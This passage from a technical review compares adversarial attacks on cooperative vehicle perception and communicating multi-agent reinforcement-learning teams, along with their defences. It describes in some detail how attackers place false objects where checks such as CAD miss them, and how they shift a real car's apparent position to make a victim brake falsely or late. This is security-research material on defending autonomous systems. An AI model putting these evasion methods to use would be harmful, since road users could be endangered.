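Without a defence, the older attacks did slightly more damage at this threshold. Their advantage disappeared once the receiver could reject the sender.

The attack is weaker when the attacker doesn't have the victim's network. On the simulated OPV2V dataset, perturbations made for one system lowered another's AP at the 0.7 threshold by between 4 points (81 to 77) and 39 points (89 to 50). In four of the six pairings, ROBOSAC lowered AP by a further 4 to 11 points, possibly because it discarded useful messages from honest vehicles.

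*Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that does not need access to the victim's model. The attacker prepares perturbations on several surrogate models that exclude the victim's, then reuses the resulting patterns on the road. Each perturbation takes 40 to 56 milliseconds. The attacker still needs to read the features and positions that vehicles exchange, and the victim must accept features in a compatible format.

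This version bypassed ROBOSAC and FLD at rates approaching 100%. But the bypass rate measures how often the receiver accepts the malicious sender, so a harmless message would also score well. The rate is meaningful only when considered with how much the attack degrades detection.

Lin, Huang and colleagues also propose STTrust, a defence that uses memory of earlier frames. It corrects for movement between frames, looks for objects that suddenly appear, jump or vanish, and keeps a trust record for each sender. It detected over 90% of Pretend Benign attacks. An attack that moves a real object smoothly would be a harder test.

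### Places that no other vehicle can see

The maps that vehicles share for CAD also show an attacker which areas no vehicle is observing. Tao and colleagues' attack, MVIG, represents the vehicles as a graph. Each node holds one vehicle's map of free, occupied and unknown space, and each link records how much two vehicles' views reveal about each other. A network uses the last five graphs to predict where a false object will be hardest to contradict two frames later, and the attacker puts its perturbation there. The attack can also stop when it is unlikely to succeed.

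The attacker knows the shared detection network and receives the same features and maps as everyone else. If the vehicles don't share maps, the attacker estimates their blind areas from the features. On Adv-OPV2V, a simulated benchmark with three to five vehicles per scene, MVIG added a false object in 94.3% of undefended cases and hid a real one in 96.8%. The next table shows how often each defence stopped the attack. GCP, an earlier defence by the same group, also checks whether objects move plausibly over time.

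| Attack | ROBOSAC | CP-Guard | GCP | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False object, Zhang and colleagues | 12.0% | 18.1% | 12.2% | 83.5% |
| False object, MVIG | 14.8% | 17.2% | 13.0% | 32.0% |
| Hidden object, Zhang and colleagues | 14.2% | 21.4% | 15.0% | 90.1% |
| Hidden object, MVIG | 12.2% | 21.3% | 14.2% | 78.2% |

Tao and colleagues report that MVIG reduces defence success by "up to 62%". This is the relative fall from 83.5% to 32.0% when the attacker adds false objects and the defence is CAD. The other defences already stopped few targeted attacks, so careful placement made little difference against them. It also helped less for hiding objects, because the attacker cannot choose where real cars are.

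Even the gain against CAD is uncertain. Tao and colleagues also report the share of malicious transmissions that CAD flagged, which fell much less, from 71.2% to 58.7%. They don't explain why two similar measures differ so much. CAD's false positive rate rose from 0.8% to 9.1%.

In their other tests, attackers were more likely to stay hidden if they gave up some control over where a false object appeared and how long it lasted. CAD stopped 40.2% of false objects when the attacker had to place them within a 15-metre zone, but 14.8% when the zone was 50 metres, where many positions matter less to the victim's driving. It stopped 32.0% of attacks when the attacker kept the object in place for no extra frames, and 63.2% with three extra frames, which last 0.3 seconds.

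Honest witnesses helped too. CAD stopped 15.1% of attacks with one honest vehicle present and 36.2% with three.

### Several attackers in a system that sends selectively

Where2comm saves bandwidth by sending only the parts of a feature map that seem important. A sender picks places where it is confident it has detected an object, and in later rounds favours places the receiver has requested. The receiver also gives more weight to features with high confidence, so the sender has some control over its own influence, as it does through the signatures in TarMAC.

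In *GLST*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Pretend Benign on this system using OPV2V. One to four white-box attackers each computed their own perturbation. The table gives AP at the 0.5 threshold, rescaled to 0–100, and the number of false objects per frame without a defence.

| Attackers | No defence | ROBOSAC | LUCIA | GLST | False objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | – | – | – | 0.9 |
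| 1 | 37 | 49 | 85 | 82 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 22 | 75 | 25 | 79 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 17 | 66 | 13 | 67 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 9 | 50 | 11 | 67 | 6.0 |

A single PGD attacker added about 30 false objects per frame, so Pretend Benign looks far more normal. LUCIA handled one such attacker well but failed with two. It compares senders' features with one another, so attackers with similar false features make each other look trustworthy. With two attackers, its average trust score was 0.68 for honest vehicles and 0.62 for malicious ones.

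GLST, He and colleagues' own defence, adds two comparisons between vehicles' features. Both focus on places where the receiver's features are strong but its detections are uncertain. The first measures how far each sender's features are from the receiver's or, in groups of more than three vehicles, from a trust-weighted average. The second checks whether the spatial pattern of the sender's features resembles that of the receiver's. With two attackers, GLST's average trust scores were 0.32 for honest vehicles and 0.02 for malicious ones. None of these attackers tried to evade GLST.

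ROBOSAC did better against two attackers than against one, perhaps because two attackers caused enough errors for it to detect. It also recovered part of the loss here, whereas it had recovered nothing on V2V4Real. How well Pretend Benign evades a defence therefore depends on the system and data.

He and colleagues measure recovered AP instead of detection rates, and they give no score for a vehicle that ignores all messages. They argue that selective sending amplifies the attack, but they did not test the attack on a system that sends complete feature maps, so their experiments don't isolate the effect of selective sending.

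### When the victim's own data may be false

Most of these defences treat the receiver's own view as reliable, but Yu, Wu and colleagues do not. Their attacker can go beyond manipulating messages and also corrupt the victim's feature map, for example by firing laser pulses at its lidar.

Their defence, PRBI, compares two groups of vehicles with the last trusted frame. The results also reveal how many vehicles are malicious. If each vehicle joins a group at random, each of $k$ attackers has an even chance of being left out, so the group is clean with probability $2^{-k}$. If a share $\eta$ of the checks pass, then

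$$k \approx \log_2(1/\eta).$$

With two attackers, about a quarter of the checks should pass, and 25.8% did in a test with five vehicles. PRBI then removes the vehicles that almost never appear in a passing group, which may include the receiver itself.

On V2X-Sim, PRBI took about two to four frames on average to identify every malicious vehicle in a group of five, and it wrongly accused at most 6% of honest vehicles. It needed 2.5 checks per frame, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC and 6.7 for CP-Guard's sampling method. Larger groups take much longer. The estimate settled after about 100 frames with 15 vehicles and took up to 500 frames with 20, or 50 seconds at ten scans a second.

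PRBI recovers between 79.4% and 86.9% of the AP that V2VNet lost to the attacks, although the abstract gives these figures as percentages of "pre-attack levels" of precision.

The tests cover only standard gradient attacks, which change many detections at once. Adding one false car would barely change the agreement between frames. Each accepted frame also becomes the reference for the next, so an attacker who makes changes gradually might never trigger a check.

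### Why average precision says little about driving

Average precision (AP) counts a parked car behind the victim as much as a car braking in front of it. Suppose a perfect detector finds all 20 cars in a scene and scores 100. If an attack hides five cars parked behind the victim, AP falls to 75, but the victim drives as before. If the attack instead adds one false car in the victim's lane, AP stays at about 95 or higher, but the victim may brake hard.

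Errors also have to last to change how a vehicle drives, because its software usually tracks objects over several scans, predicts where they will go and plans a path around them. A false object that appears in only one scan may never be tracked, but a small error repeated in the same direction can look like real movement.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* criticises Pretend Benign on this point. In one example scene, the closest false detection is more than 20 metres from the victim, which is often too far away to matter. The criticism is fair for many blind spots, but a parked van can hide a pedestrian a few metres ahead.

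A message can also affect driving without causing a false detection. *CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues) perturbs messages so that the victim's perception takes longer to run. A defence that compares detections can't help until perception finishes.

### Moving a real car by half a metre

PosePert, the attack in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, changes the apparent position of a real car. *Stealthy Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang and Mao, 2024) presented an earlier version of the idea. In a "move-in" attack, a car in the next lane seems to drift towards the victim's lane, so the victim brakes. In a "move-out" attack, a car that partly blocks the lane seems to be out of the way, so the victim brakes late or not at all.

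The attacker knows the detection network but not the victim's tracking, prediction or planning software. It has only its own data and earlier messages, not the other vehicles' current features.

To make a car appear half a metre from its true position, PosePert simulates the lidar returns from the car at the new position, converts them into features, and amplifies them so that they outweigh the honest vehicles' features. A small network then corrects the result for the particular scene. Erasing the car and adding a copy doesn't work well over such a short distance, because the two positions overlap and the changes interfere with each other. PosePert takes 36 milliseconds, but this was measured on a server's graphics card, not an in-vehicle computer.

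For shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres, the attack succeeded in 75% to 94% of 300 simulated cases, depending on the fusion model, and in 76% of 200 cases from the real-world V2X-Real recordings. An attack counted as successful if the detected box overlapped the false position by more than 0.5. When limited to one gradient step per scan, the attack succeeded in 9% to 19% of cases.

Small shifts are hard for CAD to detect. A 4-metre-long car that moves sideways by half a metre covers about 2 square metres of previously empty road, which is below CAD's threshold of about 2.7 square metres.

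The attacker replans after every scan. It tracks the cars around it, predicts their movements, and looks for a car near the victim that could change the victim's plans if it appeared to be somewhere else. It then chooses false positions for that car over the next few scans, sends the first, observes the traffic again and adjusts the rest. Each false position must stay within 0.5 metres of the car's true position.

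Even such a small error can matter because predictors project a car's apparent motion forward. Suppose the sideways shift grows from zero to 0.5 metres over three scans, or 0.2 seconds. The car then appears to be moving sideways at 2.5 metres a second. A predictor that continues this motion for two seconds puts the car 5 metres to the side, more than a lane's width. Real trackers smooth out sudden movements, so the effect is usually smaller. In the experiments, the median prediction error was about 3 to 5 metres. The paper also reports average deviations of almost 10 metres, but this is close to the target set in the attacker's planner, not what the attack typically achieved.

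### From prediction errors to braking

The researchers first tried the move-in attack on recorded traffic. They counted a case as dangerous if the victim's software predicted that the other car would come within 3 metres, close enough to trigger emergency braking.

| What the attacker knows about the predictor | Simulated traffic, three fusion models | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | 25–46% | 11% |
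| Can query it | 19–28% | 7% |
| Uses a different predictor | 38–50% | 9% |

The 25% to 50% range in the paper's summary covers only the simulated data. On the real recordings, the attack created a dangerous prediction in about 10% of cases. The attack was no weaker when the attacker didn't know the victim's predictor, probably because the false movement had already entered the tracker.

Cars in recorded data can't react, so the researchers also ran the attack in CARLA, a driving simulator. The victim used the shared features to detect objects, track them, predict their paths and control its speed. The victim and the attacker were the only connected vehicles, so no honest third vehicle could dilute or contradict the false features.

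| Attack | Effect | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Move-in | Victim braked on a clear road | 9 of 12 |
| Move-out | Victim braked late | 4 of 10 |

In the move-in runs, the victim slowed by an average of 11.7 km/h, just over half its speed, within a second. In the successful move-out runs, when the victim decided to brake, the time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5, and to 0.1 seconds in the worst case, which was too late to stop. The study illustrates a collision but doesn't report how many of the ten runs ended in one. The victim used adaptive cruise control, which adjusts only speed, so these runs don't test whether a false position can make a car swerve.

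With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 47% to 91% for false braking and 17% to 69% for late braking. The victim was also driving at only about 22 km/h in the typical move-in run. At that speed, false braking is mostly a nuisance unless another car is close behind, but late braking endangers whoever is ahead.

These runs are nevertheless stronger evidence than a drop in AP, because the car's reaction changed what happened next. They show that a message-only attack can change how the victim drives even when its own lidar is working normally.

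### What an object-level defence catches

A shift affects less than 0.04% of the positions in a feature map, so it barely changes the scene-wide feature comparisons that LUCIA and MADE use. With thresholds set to raise false alarms in 5% of clean cases, LUCIA and MADE detected 4% to 8% of the half-metre attacks, barely better than chance. CAD detected 5% to 13%.

The study's own defence, PoseGuard, checks individual objects. It selects those that could affect the victim's path, keeps those where the shared detection disagrees with the victim's own, and compares the vehicles' features around each one. At the same false alarm rate, it caught 58% to 84% of the half-metre attacks in simulated traffic and 49% to 53% in the real recordings. It also raised an alarm in all 22 CARLA runs.

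PoseGuard mostly detects the amplification. The researchers also tested PosePert without the amplification or the correcting network. The results below are for single scans with shifts of up to 2 metres.

| System | Full attack succeeded | PoseGuard caught it | Simple attack succeeded | PoseGuard caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, simulated | 75.0% | 96.0% | 41.7% | 9.3% |
| V2VNet, simulated | 94.0% | 99.3% | 67.7% | 15.0% |
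| CoBEVT, simulated | 93.3% | 98.0% | 62.0% | 10.0% |
| AttFusion, real recordings | 76.0% | 80.5% | 58.0% | 9.0% |

An attacker who knows about PoseGuard could therefore become almost undetectable to it by accepting a lower success rate. The study presents this as a trade-off for the attacker, but the simple attack still worked more than half the time on three of the four systems. The study didn't test the attack in the driving system, so its effect on braking is unknown.

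PoseGuard also does no more than raise an alarm, and leaves the response to future work. The victim could fall back on its own detection, but that would help only with cars it can see. False alarms could be a problem too. If scans are independent, a 5% false alarm rate at ten scans a second means one false alarm every two seconds on average for each object that reaches the final comparison. The total depends heavily on how many objects the earlier steps remove, but the main detection results test only the final comparison.

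### Drivers that act on messages directly

A reinforcement-learning driver may map messages directly to actions, without a separate detector, tracker or planner. In Parada and Angeloudis' simulations, each car accelerates, brakes or changes lanes based on its own observation and its teammates' learned messages. The attacker uses gradients to make the worst actions more likely, and attacks only when a car's policy strongly favors one action.

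Before the attack, every team completed more than 99% of its test episodes. The table shows each team's success rate when first attacked. IC3Net and MAGIC are existing communication methods, and TrustCommNet is Parada and Angeloudis' defence.

| Method | Highway | Intersection | Lane merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC3Net | 75.5% | 34.0% | 32.5% |
| MAGIC | 90.8% | 52.0% | 84.0% |
| TrustCommNet | 99.3% | 99.0% | 97.6% |

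In a separate test at an intersection with eight cars, IC3Net's success rate fell from 25.6% with one attacker to 3.8% with five. MAGIC stayed between 41% and 45%, and TrustCommNet stayed at about 99%.

These failure rates can't be compared directly with PosePert's braking rates, because an episode can involve many attacked decisions and the simulator is much simpler than CARLA. But the two attacks face different obstacles. With PosePert, the attacker has to create an error that persists through tracking and prediction and then affects a planner the attacker doesn't know. An attacker with the policy's gradient can target the action directly, and nothing smooths out the error before the car acts.

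Without a separate perception stage, the defender also loses the ability to compare a detected box's position with the victim's lidar, because a learned message has no such plain meaning. TrustCommNet instead uses a teammate's position and past behaviour to predict what that car should be sending. If the actual message differs too much from the prediction, TrustCommNet blocks it and builds a replacement from the prediction and the receiver's own observation.

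A car still succeeds 99% of the time when the replacement is used instead of a teammate's real message, so the messages may contain little that the cars couldn't work out from one another's positions. A no-communication baseline would help to settle this, but the study doesn't include one.

Parada and Angeloudis call their attacker adaptive, but its objective rewards only causing bad actions, not getting past the trust check. An attacker trained to stay close to the predicted message would be a harder test. They also assume that every car knows the others' true positions, so the results don't show what would happen if a malicious sender also lied about its position.

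## How much damage messages do compared with actions

A corrupted agent can broadcast a message to all its teammates in one time step, but the message does no harm until a teammate's policy acts on it. The agent's own harmful actions affect the environment directly, whether or not its teammates trust it, but they are limited to what one agent can do, such as blocking one aisle or wasting its own shots.

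Let $D_{msg}(R)$ be the largest loss that false messages to a set of receivers $R$ can cause, and $D_{ctrl}(R)$ the largest loss from taking direct control of the same receivers. Then

$$D_{msg}(R) \le D_{ctrl}(R),$$

because a hijacker could make an agent do anything that a message can make it do. No such rule links a sender's messages to the same sender's actions. If a sender has nine receivers, its messages could at worst do as much damage as nine hijacked agents, while its own actions are those of one. How close messages come to this ceiling depends on the receivers' policies. Xue and colleagues' malicious sender cut the return of a predator team by 33% to 40%, while Standen and colleagues' small changes to RIAL's two-number code had little effect.

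### A game with two doors

In this invented game, 10 points lie behind one of two doors. A sender knows which door it is, and two receivers must both choose that door to collect the points. If the receivers ignore the sender, their best plan is to agree on a door in advance, which earns 5 points on average, compared with 2.5 if they guess separately. The table gives the team's average score per round.

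| What the sender does | Receivers trust it | Receivers do the opposite | Receivers ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Always lies | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Names a door at random | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tells the truth, but blocks the right door in 60% of rounds | 4 | 0 | 2 |

If the receivers trust the sender's lies, the team loses all 10 points and does worse than it would without messages. But the receivers can guarantee themselves 5 points by ignoring the sender. If they know that it always lies, they can earn the full 10 by choosing the door it didn't name.

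Suppose the sender lies in a share $q$ of the rounds. Receivers who know $q$ can earn

$$\max\{10(1-q),\ 10q,\ 5\}.$$

This is lowest, at 5, when $q = 1/2$. The message is then no better than a coin toss, so the receivers gain nothing by trusting it or by inverting it. Once receivers have adapted to a lying sender, the sender can at most remove the benefit of communication.

The damage from blocking the door has no such limit. The team earns 4 when the sender blocks the right door 60% of the time, and ignoring the sender's true messages would reduce this to 2. If the sender could block the door in every round, the team would earn nothing, no matter what the receivers did.

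In most of the attack experiments, the victims' networks are frozen, so the victims cannot learn $q$ or switch to a policy that works without messages, and only the "trust" column applies to them. Blumenkamp and Prorok's honest agents recovered when they could retrain.

A false message also does more damage when more agents rely on it. If ten pairs of receivers played in ten identical rooms and relied on one sender, a false broadcast would reduce their total score by 100 points per round, while an agent blocking one doorway would reduce it by at most 10.

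### Rewriting a minority of one agent's messages

Sun and colleagues tested an attacker that could write anything in up to three of the messages one victim received. In their first task, FoodCollector, nine agents search a map for food of their own colour. An agent loses 0.5 points per step until it has eaten all its food, and 1 more each time it touches poison. When an agent sees food of another agent's colour, it tells that agent where the food is. In the second task, InventoryManager, ten distributors stock three products for 300 buyers and tell each other what their customers have asked for. Each distributor loses points when its stock does not match demand.

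Some attacks followed simple rules, such as sending random values in FoodCollector or reporting the best-selling product as the worst-selling in InventoryManager. A stronger attacker learned its messages by reinforcement learning, using the negative of the victim's reward as its own reward. Undefended victims' rewards fell sharply under attack, and the learned attacks sometimes reduced them below the rewards of agents that never communicated.

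Those agents had trained without messages, so they provide a true no-communication baseline, which most of the reinforcement-learning studies lack. The result is good evidence that false messages can leave agents who trust them worse off than if they had no communication, as in the two-door game. Training the agents against a learned attacker did not help. Sun and colleagues suggest that the attacker's changes to the messages were too large, and that the agents could not know which channels would carry them.

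In both tasks, however, an agent's actions do not affect the other agents. A traitor that drove into poison at every step would lose only its own points. Because agents can hurt each other only through messages, the experiments cannot show how the damage from messages compares with the damage from actions in a task where agents share space or depend on one another's work.

In Sun and colleagues' Ablated Message Ensemble, an agent derives a suggested action from each of many small sets of messages, then combines the suggestions. In a team of nine, each agent receives eight messages, which form $\binom{8}{2} = 28$ pairs. If two messages are false, $\binom{6}{2} = 15$ pairs are clean and 13 contain at least one false message. When actions are continuous, such as an acceleration, the agent takes the median of the 28 suggestions in each dimension. Because most pairs are clean, the median must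 lie within the range of the clean suggestions. When actions are discrete, the agent takes the action with the most votes, and the guarantee holds only if that action gets at least 14, because the false messages can influence 13. With three false messages, only 10 of the 28 pairs are clean, so the median guarantee fails, although in the tests the defended agents still did much better than undefended ones. Using one message at a time would restore the median guarantee, since 5 of the 8 messages are clean, but each suggestion would then rest on less information. The conference version, *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning Against Adversarial Multi-Agent Communication* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), keeps the same limit on the attacker.

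### What one corrupted body can do

Most of the evidence on harmful team members comes from standard StarCraft teams, which do not send messages. An *observation attack* falsifies what an agent sees, so that the agent's own policy chooses a bad action. An *action attack* replaces the policy and controls the agent directly. Observation attacks are more like message attacks, which also work only through the victim's policy.

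Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried both on the same agent. Their team of two Stalkers and three Zealots fights an identical team controlled by the game. They first took control of one Stalker and compared several ways of choosing its actions, running 500 battles for each.

| How the Stalker's actions are chosen | Team reward | Battles won |
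|---|---|---|
| Its own policy | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Lowest estimated value for the team | 10.58 | 1.4% |
| Lowest Q-value for the Stalker | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Policy trained to lower the team's reward | 9.39 | 0% |
| Same, but favouring actions that are easier to induce | 9.35 | 0% |

They then restored the Stalker's own policy and falsified its observations to make it choose the same actions as the policy in the last row. This lowered the team's reward by 10.62, compared with 10.65 for direct control. An attacker who knows the victim's network can therefore do almost as much damage by falsifying the victim's inputs as by controlling the victim directly. A message attack on the same agent would probably do less damage, since a message is usually only part of a receiver's input.

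Much of the damage required no skill. Random actions account for 8.90 of the 10.65 points lost, probably because a team with one useless fighter rarely wins an even five-against-five battle. A malicious sender that keeps fighting normally does not deprive its team of a fighter, so it can only do damage through the effect of its messages on its teammates.

*Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2022) also tested both kinds of attack on the same teams. Some teams learned with QMIX, which estimates Q-values, and others with MAPPO, a multi-agent form of PPO. In the action attack, a "traitor" agent trained to make its team lose while its teammates' policies stayed fixed. The table shows the share of 32 battles won.

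| Team | Method | No attack | False observations | One traitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | QMIX | 96.9% | 9.4% | 0% |
| 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | MAPPO | 100% | 65.6% | 0% |
| 11 Marines | QMIX | 100% | 0% | 6.3% |
| 11 Marines | MAPPO | 100% | 31.3% | 0% |

The traitor did more damage in three of the four cases, but the two attacks were limited in very different ways. The observation attack took one gradient step, changed each number in the observation by at most 0.05, and was designed only to make the best action less likely. It also seems to have affected the whole team. The traitor was a single agent, but it could take any action and had learned over many battles which ones did the most harm.

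A traitor may be worse than a missing teammate. On the original version of that map, ten Marines beat eleven opponents almost every time. A team of eleven that included a traitor almost always lost. Guo and colleagues report that the traitor hid behind the others and that its behaviour affected their decisions. But the ten Marines had trained as a team of ten, while the traitor's teammates had trained as part of a team of eleven. A fairer control would remove one Marine from the trained team of eleven.

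### Steering teammates without a message

A traitor can mislead its teammates by moving, because they see where it is and react. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, built an action attack around this effect. The attacker trains a network to predict each teammate's next action. A second reinforcement-learning agent, used only during training, picks a target action for each teammate that would hurt the team in the long run. The attacker then learns from the reward

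$$r_t^{AMI} = r_t^{\alpha} + \lambda \sum_i d\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\tilde a}\big[p(\hat a_i \mid s_t, \tilde a, \mathbf{a}_t)\big],\ a_i^{target}\Big).$$

The first term, $r_t^\alpha$, rewards damage to the team. The function $d$ is larger when teammate $i$ is more likely to take its target action, and $\lambda$ weights $d$. The prediction $p$ depends on the state $s_t$ and the teammates' current actions $\mathbf{a}_t$, and the formula averages $p$ over the attacker's possible actions $\tilde a$.

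Taking the average avoids a problem with a simpler measure, the mutual information between the attacker's action and a teammate's next one. The attacker could raise the mutual information without changing its teammates' behaviour, by choosing actions that match what they were going to do anyway. When Li and colleagues put back the part of the measure that rewards this matching, the attack did worse on one simulated robot task than an older method that ignored influence altogether.

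One attack did more damage than four earlier ones in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. In a StarCraft battle with ten Marines, it split the team so that some Marines arrived late, and the team scattered its shots instead of concentrating on one enemy at a time.

Li and colleagues also tested the new attack on ten small wheeled robots that had learned in simulation to gather in one place. Under earlier attacks, the robot controlled by the attacker drove away and the other nine gathered as usual. Under the new attack, one of the nine left the group to join it. Over ten runs of each attack, the attacker's score, which rises with the distances between robots, averaged 5.43 higher than under the best earlier attack.

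This separates two effects that the StarCraft results mix together. When the traitor simply drives away, the group loses one member. Any further damage comes from the traitor steering its teammates, and here its movements drew away only one of nine. A false message about the meeting point could in principle misdirect all nine, but only if the robots relied on messages. These robots used MAPPO, which has no communication channel.

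### Comparing the two on equal terms

No study appears to have compared message attacks with action attacks using the same team, task and budget. Lin and colleagues came closest, but they falsified observations rather than messages. Blumenkamp and Prorok's comparison of open and closed links does not isolate the effect of messages, because opening the link also changed how the agents moved.

More recently, *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained StarCraft teams to be more robust by hiding parts of the agents' observations and disturbing their actions. Training worked best when neither disturbance was too weak or too strong. The experiments measure how well the teams cope after training, rather than which disturbance does more harm. The limits on the two disturbances are also in different units. One is the number of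 observation values hidden per agent, and the other is the minimum probability of disturbing an action.

Comparing messages with actions would raise the same difficulty, because no number of bad moves obviously equals changing a message by 1. Researchers could instead give both attackers the same number of attacked steps, the same amount of training or the same chance of being caught, but the answer could depend on which they choose.

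The comparison also depends on how damage is measured. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, random actions by one Stalker cut the team's reward by 45% but its wins by 97%. Comparing that drop in wins with the loss of return caused by Xue and colleagues' malicious sender would make actions look far more harmful than messages, but much of the gap could come from using different measures.

Measuring only reward can also miss some kinds of harm. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies teams that must keep within safety limits. It compares observation attacks, including one that pushes agents towards the highest predicted safety cost and another that pushes them towards the highest predicted reward. The second can do harm without lowering reward, because an agent pursuing reward may break a safety limit.

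Messages can do a different kind of damage if they reach agents that are still learning. *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) analyses agents that learn together by exchanging information with their neighbours. The adversary ignores what the others send and sends information based on its own reward, which it can falsify. The whole network then learns to maximise the adversary's objective. Because the honest agents have learned the harmful behaviour, they would presumably keep it even if the false messages stopped.

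### Whether message attacks are harder to notice

Sun and colleagues argue that message attacks are stealthier because the sender's behaviour stays normal. The StarCraft traitors support the half of this argument about actions, since they behave very oddly. Lin and colleagues' Stalker leaves its team at the start of the battle and hides until the team is nearly beaten. Guo and colleagues' traitor waits until its teammates are dead, then walks forward to be killed.

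A successful message attack changes what the victims do, so someone watching the team would see that something was wrong. Finding the cause is harder, especially if an outsider alters the messages in transit, because the apparent sender didn't send the altered version. If the sender itself is corrupted and signs its messages, a stored copy can identify it once the message is found to be false. In the two-door game, the receivers know that the message was false as soon as they open the door.

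Sun and colleagues' own appendix shows that false messages can stand out even before then. They ask what the victim would do if it received only agent $j$'s message, call that action $a_j$, and measure how far it is from the median of such actions:

$$\beta_j = \lVert a_j - \operatorname{median}_k\, a_k \rVert_1.$$

In twenty episodes with two hacked agents and six honest ones, the hacked agents had clearly higher scores on average. The test relies on honest agents having similar information. A scout that has just found the enemy would also suggest a very different action from the other agents' suggestions, so the test could flag the most useful member of the team.

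A sender's normal behaviour can even reveal that its message is false. If the sender in the two-door game had to collect points too, it might announce the left door and then walk to the right one. Piazza and Behzadan's defence checks for mismatches between what an agent reports and what it does. A sender could avoid some checks by keeping its messages within the normal range, as Mitchell and colleagues' "cautious" senders do. However, those senders did little damage once the filter was on.

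An attacker can also hide by lying only occasionally. Suppose an honest sender names the wrong door in 10% of rounds because its sensors are imperfect, and a malicious one does so in 20%. If the receivers accept a 5% risk of a false accusation, they would need about 70 rounds to have an 80% chance of telling the two apart. During those rounds, they would average 8 points per round by trusting the malicious sender, compared with 5 if they ignored it.

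Lying is more effective when the stakes are high. Suppose that one round in ten is worth 50 points instead of 10, so ten rounds are worth 140 in total. A sender that lies only in the valuable round is wrong 10% of the time, just like the honest one, but its lies lose the team 50 points, compared with an average of 14 for honest mistakes. Receivers that trust it still earn 90 points over the ten rounds, while receivers that ignore it earn 70. They could protect themselves by ignoring the sender only in the valuable rounds, if they knew which rounds those were.

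A harmful agent could use its actions in the same way. For example, a robot that blocks a doorway only when it matters most would be hard to distinguish from a clumsy one. The StarCraft traitors were conspicuous partly because their training did not reward them for blending in. No experiment seems to have tested the same detector on message and action attacks that do equal damage, so it is plausible but untested that message attacks are stealthier.

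### Limiting an agent's power through messages

The training penalty that Piazza and colleagues use to limit dependence on messages, *power regularisation*, builds on an existing measure of power based on actions. In simplified notation, agent $j$'s power over agent $i$ is

$$\rho_{act} = Q_i(a_j) - \min_{a'} Q_i(a'), \qquad \rho_{msg} = Q_i(m_j) - \min_{m'} Q_i(m').$$

Two quantities compare the damage agent $j$ can do to agent $i$ through actions and through messages. The first is how much return $i$ would lose if $j$ took the worst possible action instead of its usual one. The second is how much return $i$ would lose if $j$ sent the worst possible message instead of its usual one.

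In the two-door game, an honest sender has a power of 10 over trusting receivers through its messages, and the same power through its actions if it can always block the door. If the receivers ignore its messages, its power through them falls to zero, but the receivers score 5 points less. Its power through blocking the door falls only to 5, and only because the receivers have fewer points to lose.

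These two measures would express the damage from messages and actions in the same unit, lost return, but Piazza and colleagues do not use them to compare the two. Their training penalty assumes a hostile action and a hostile message at the same time, so their experiments do not show how much damage each does alone.

Their first experiment also has two doors, but with different rules. A red agent and a blue agent must each open a door, and a third agent tells the blue one whether the red one is on its side. The pair earns 1 point for opening both doors at the first opportunity and half a point for doing so one step later. The step counts in the table include one step for communication.

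| Blue agent | Test | Blue agent's reward | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Cooperative | 1.000 | 2.00 |
| Power regularisation | Cooperative | 0.464 | 3.00 |
| Ordinary training | Hostile, with adversarial messages | 0.368 | 3.64 |
| Power regularisation | Hostile, with adversarial messages | 0.497 | 3.02 |

The regularised agent took one step longer, which suggests that it waited to see the red door open instead of relying on the message. This raised its reward by 0.129 in the hostile test but lowered it by 0.536 in the cooperative one. If the same ordinary agent produced both the 1.000 and the 0.368, the regularised agent would earn a higher average reward only if more than about 80% of episodes were hostile. A designer might still accept the lower reward if a single failure would be very serious.

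The second experiment is a version of Predator-Prey in which three predators look for one prey on a $5 \times 5$ grid.

| Predators' training | Honest messages | No messages | Competitive setting, messages on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| Power regularisation | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The ordinary team's success rate fell from 100% to 84% when its messages were switched off, and to 0% in the competitive setting. Part of the drop to 0% may come from the competitors' movements rather than their messages. The regularised team succeeded every time, with no apparent drawback, but success here means finding the prey within 20 steps, so the figures would not show whether the predators took longer within that limit.

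The task is also easy for this method because each predator sees the nine cells around it on a grid of 25 and can find the prey without help. Piazza and colleagues chose both tasks because each has more than one acceptable solution, which the method needs. On the StarCraft map with the scout, the penalty could only train the fighters to ignore the one teammate that can find the enemy. The method also measures each agent's power separately, so it could miss a group of senders that have little influence individually but a lot together. Piazza and colleagues note that training against such coalitions could take a lot of computation.
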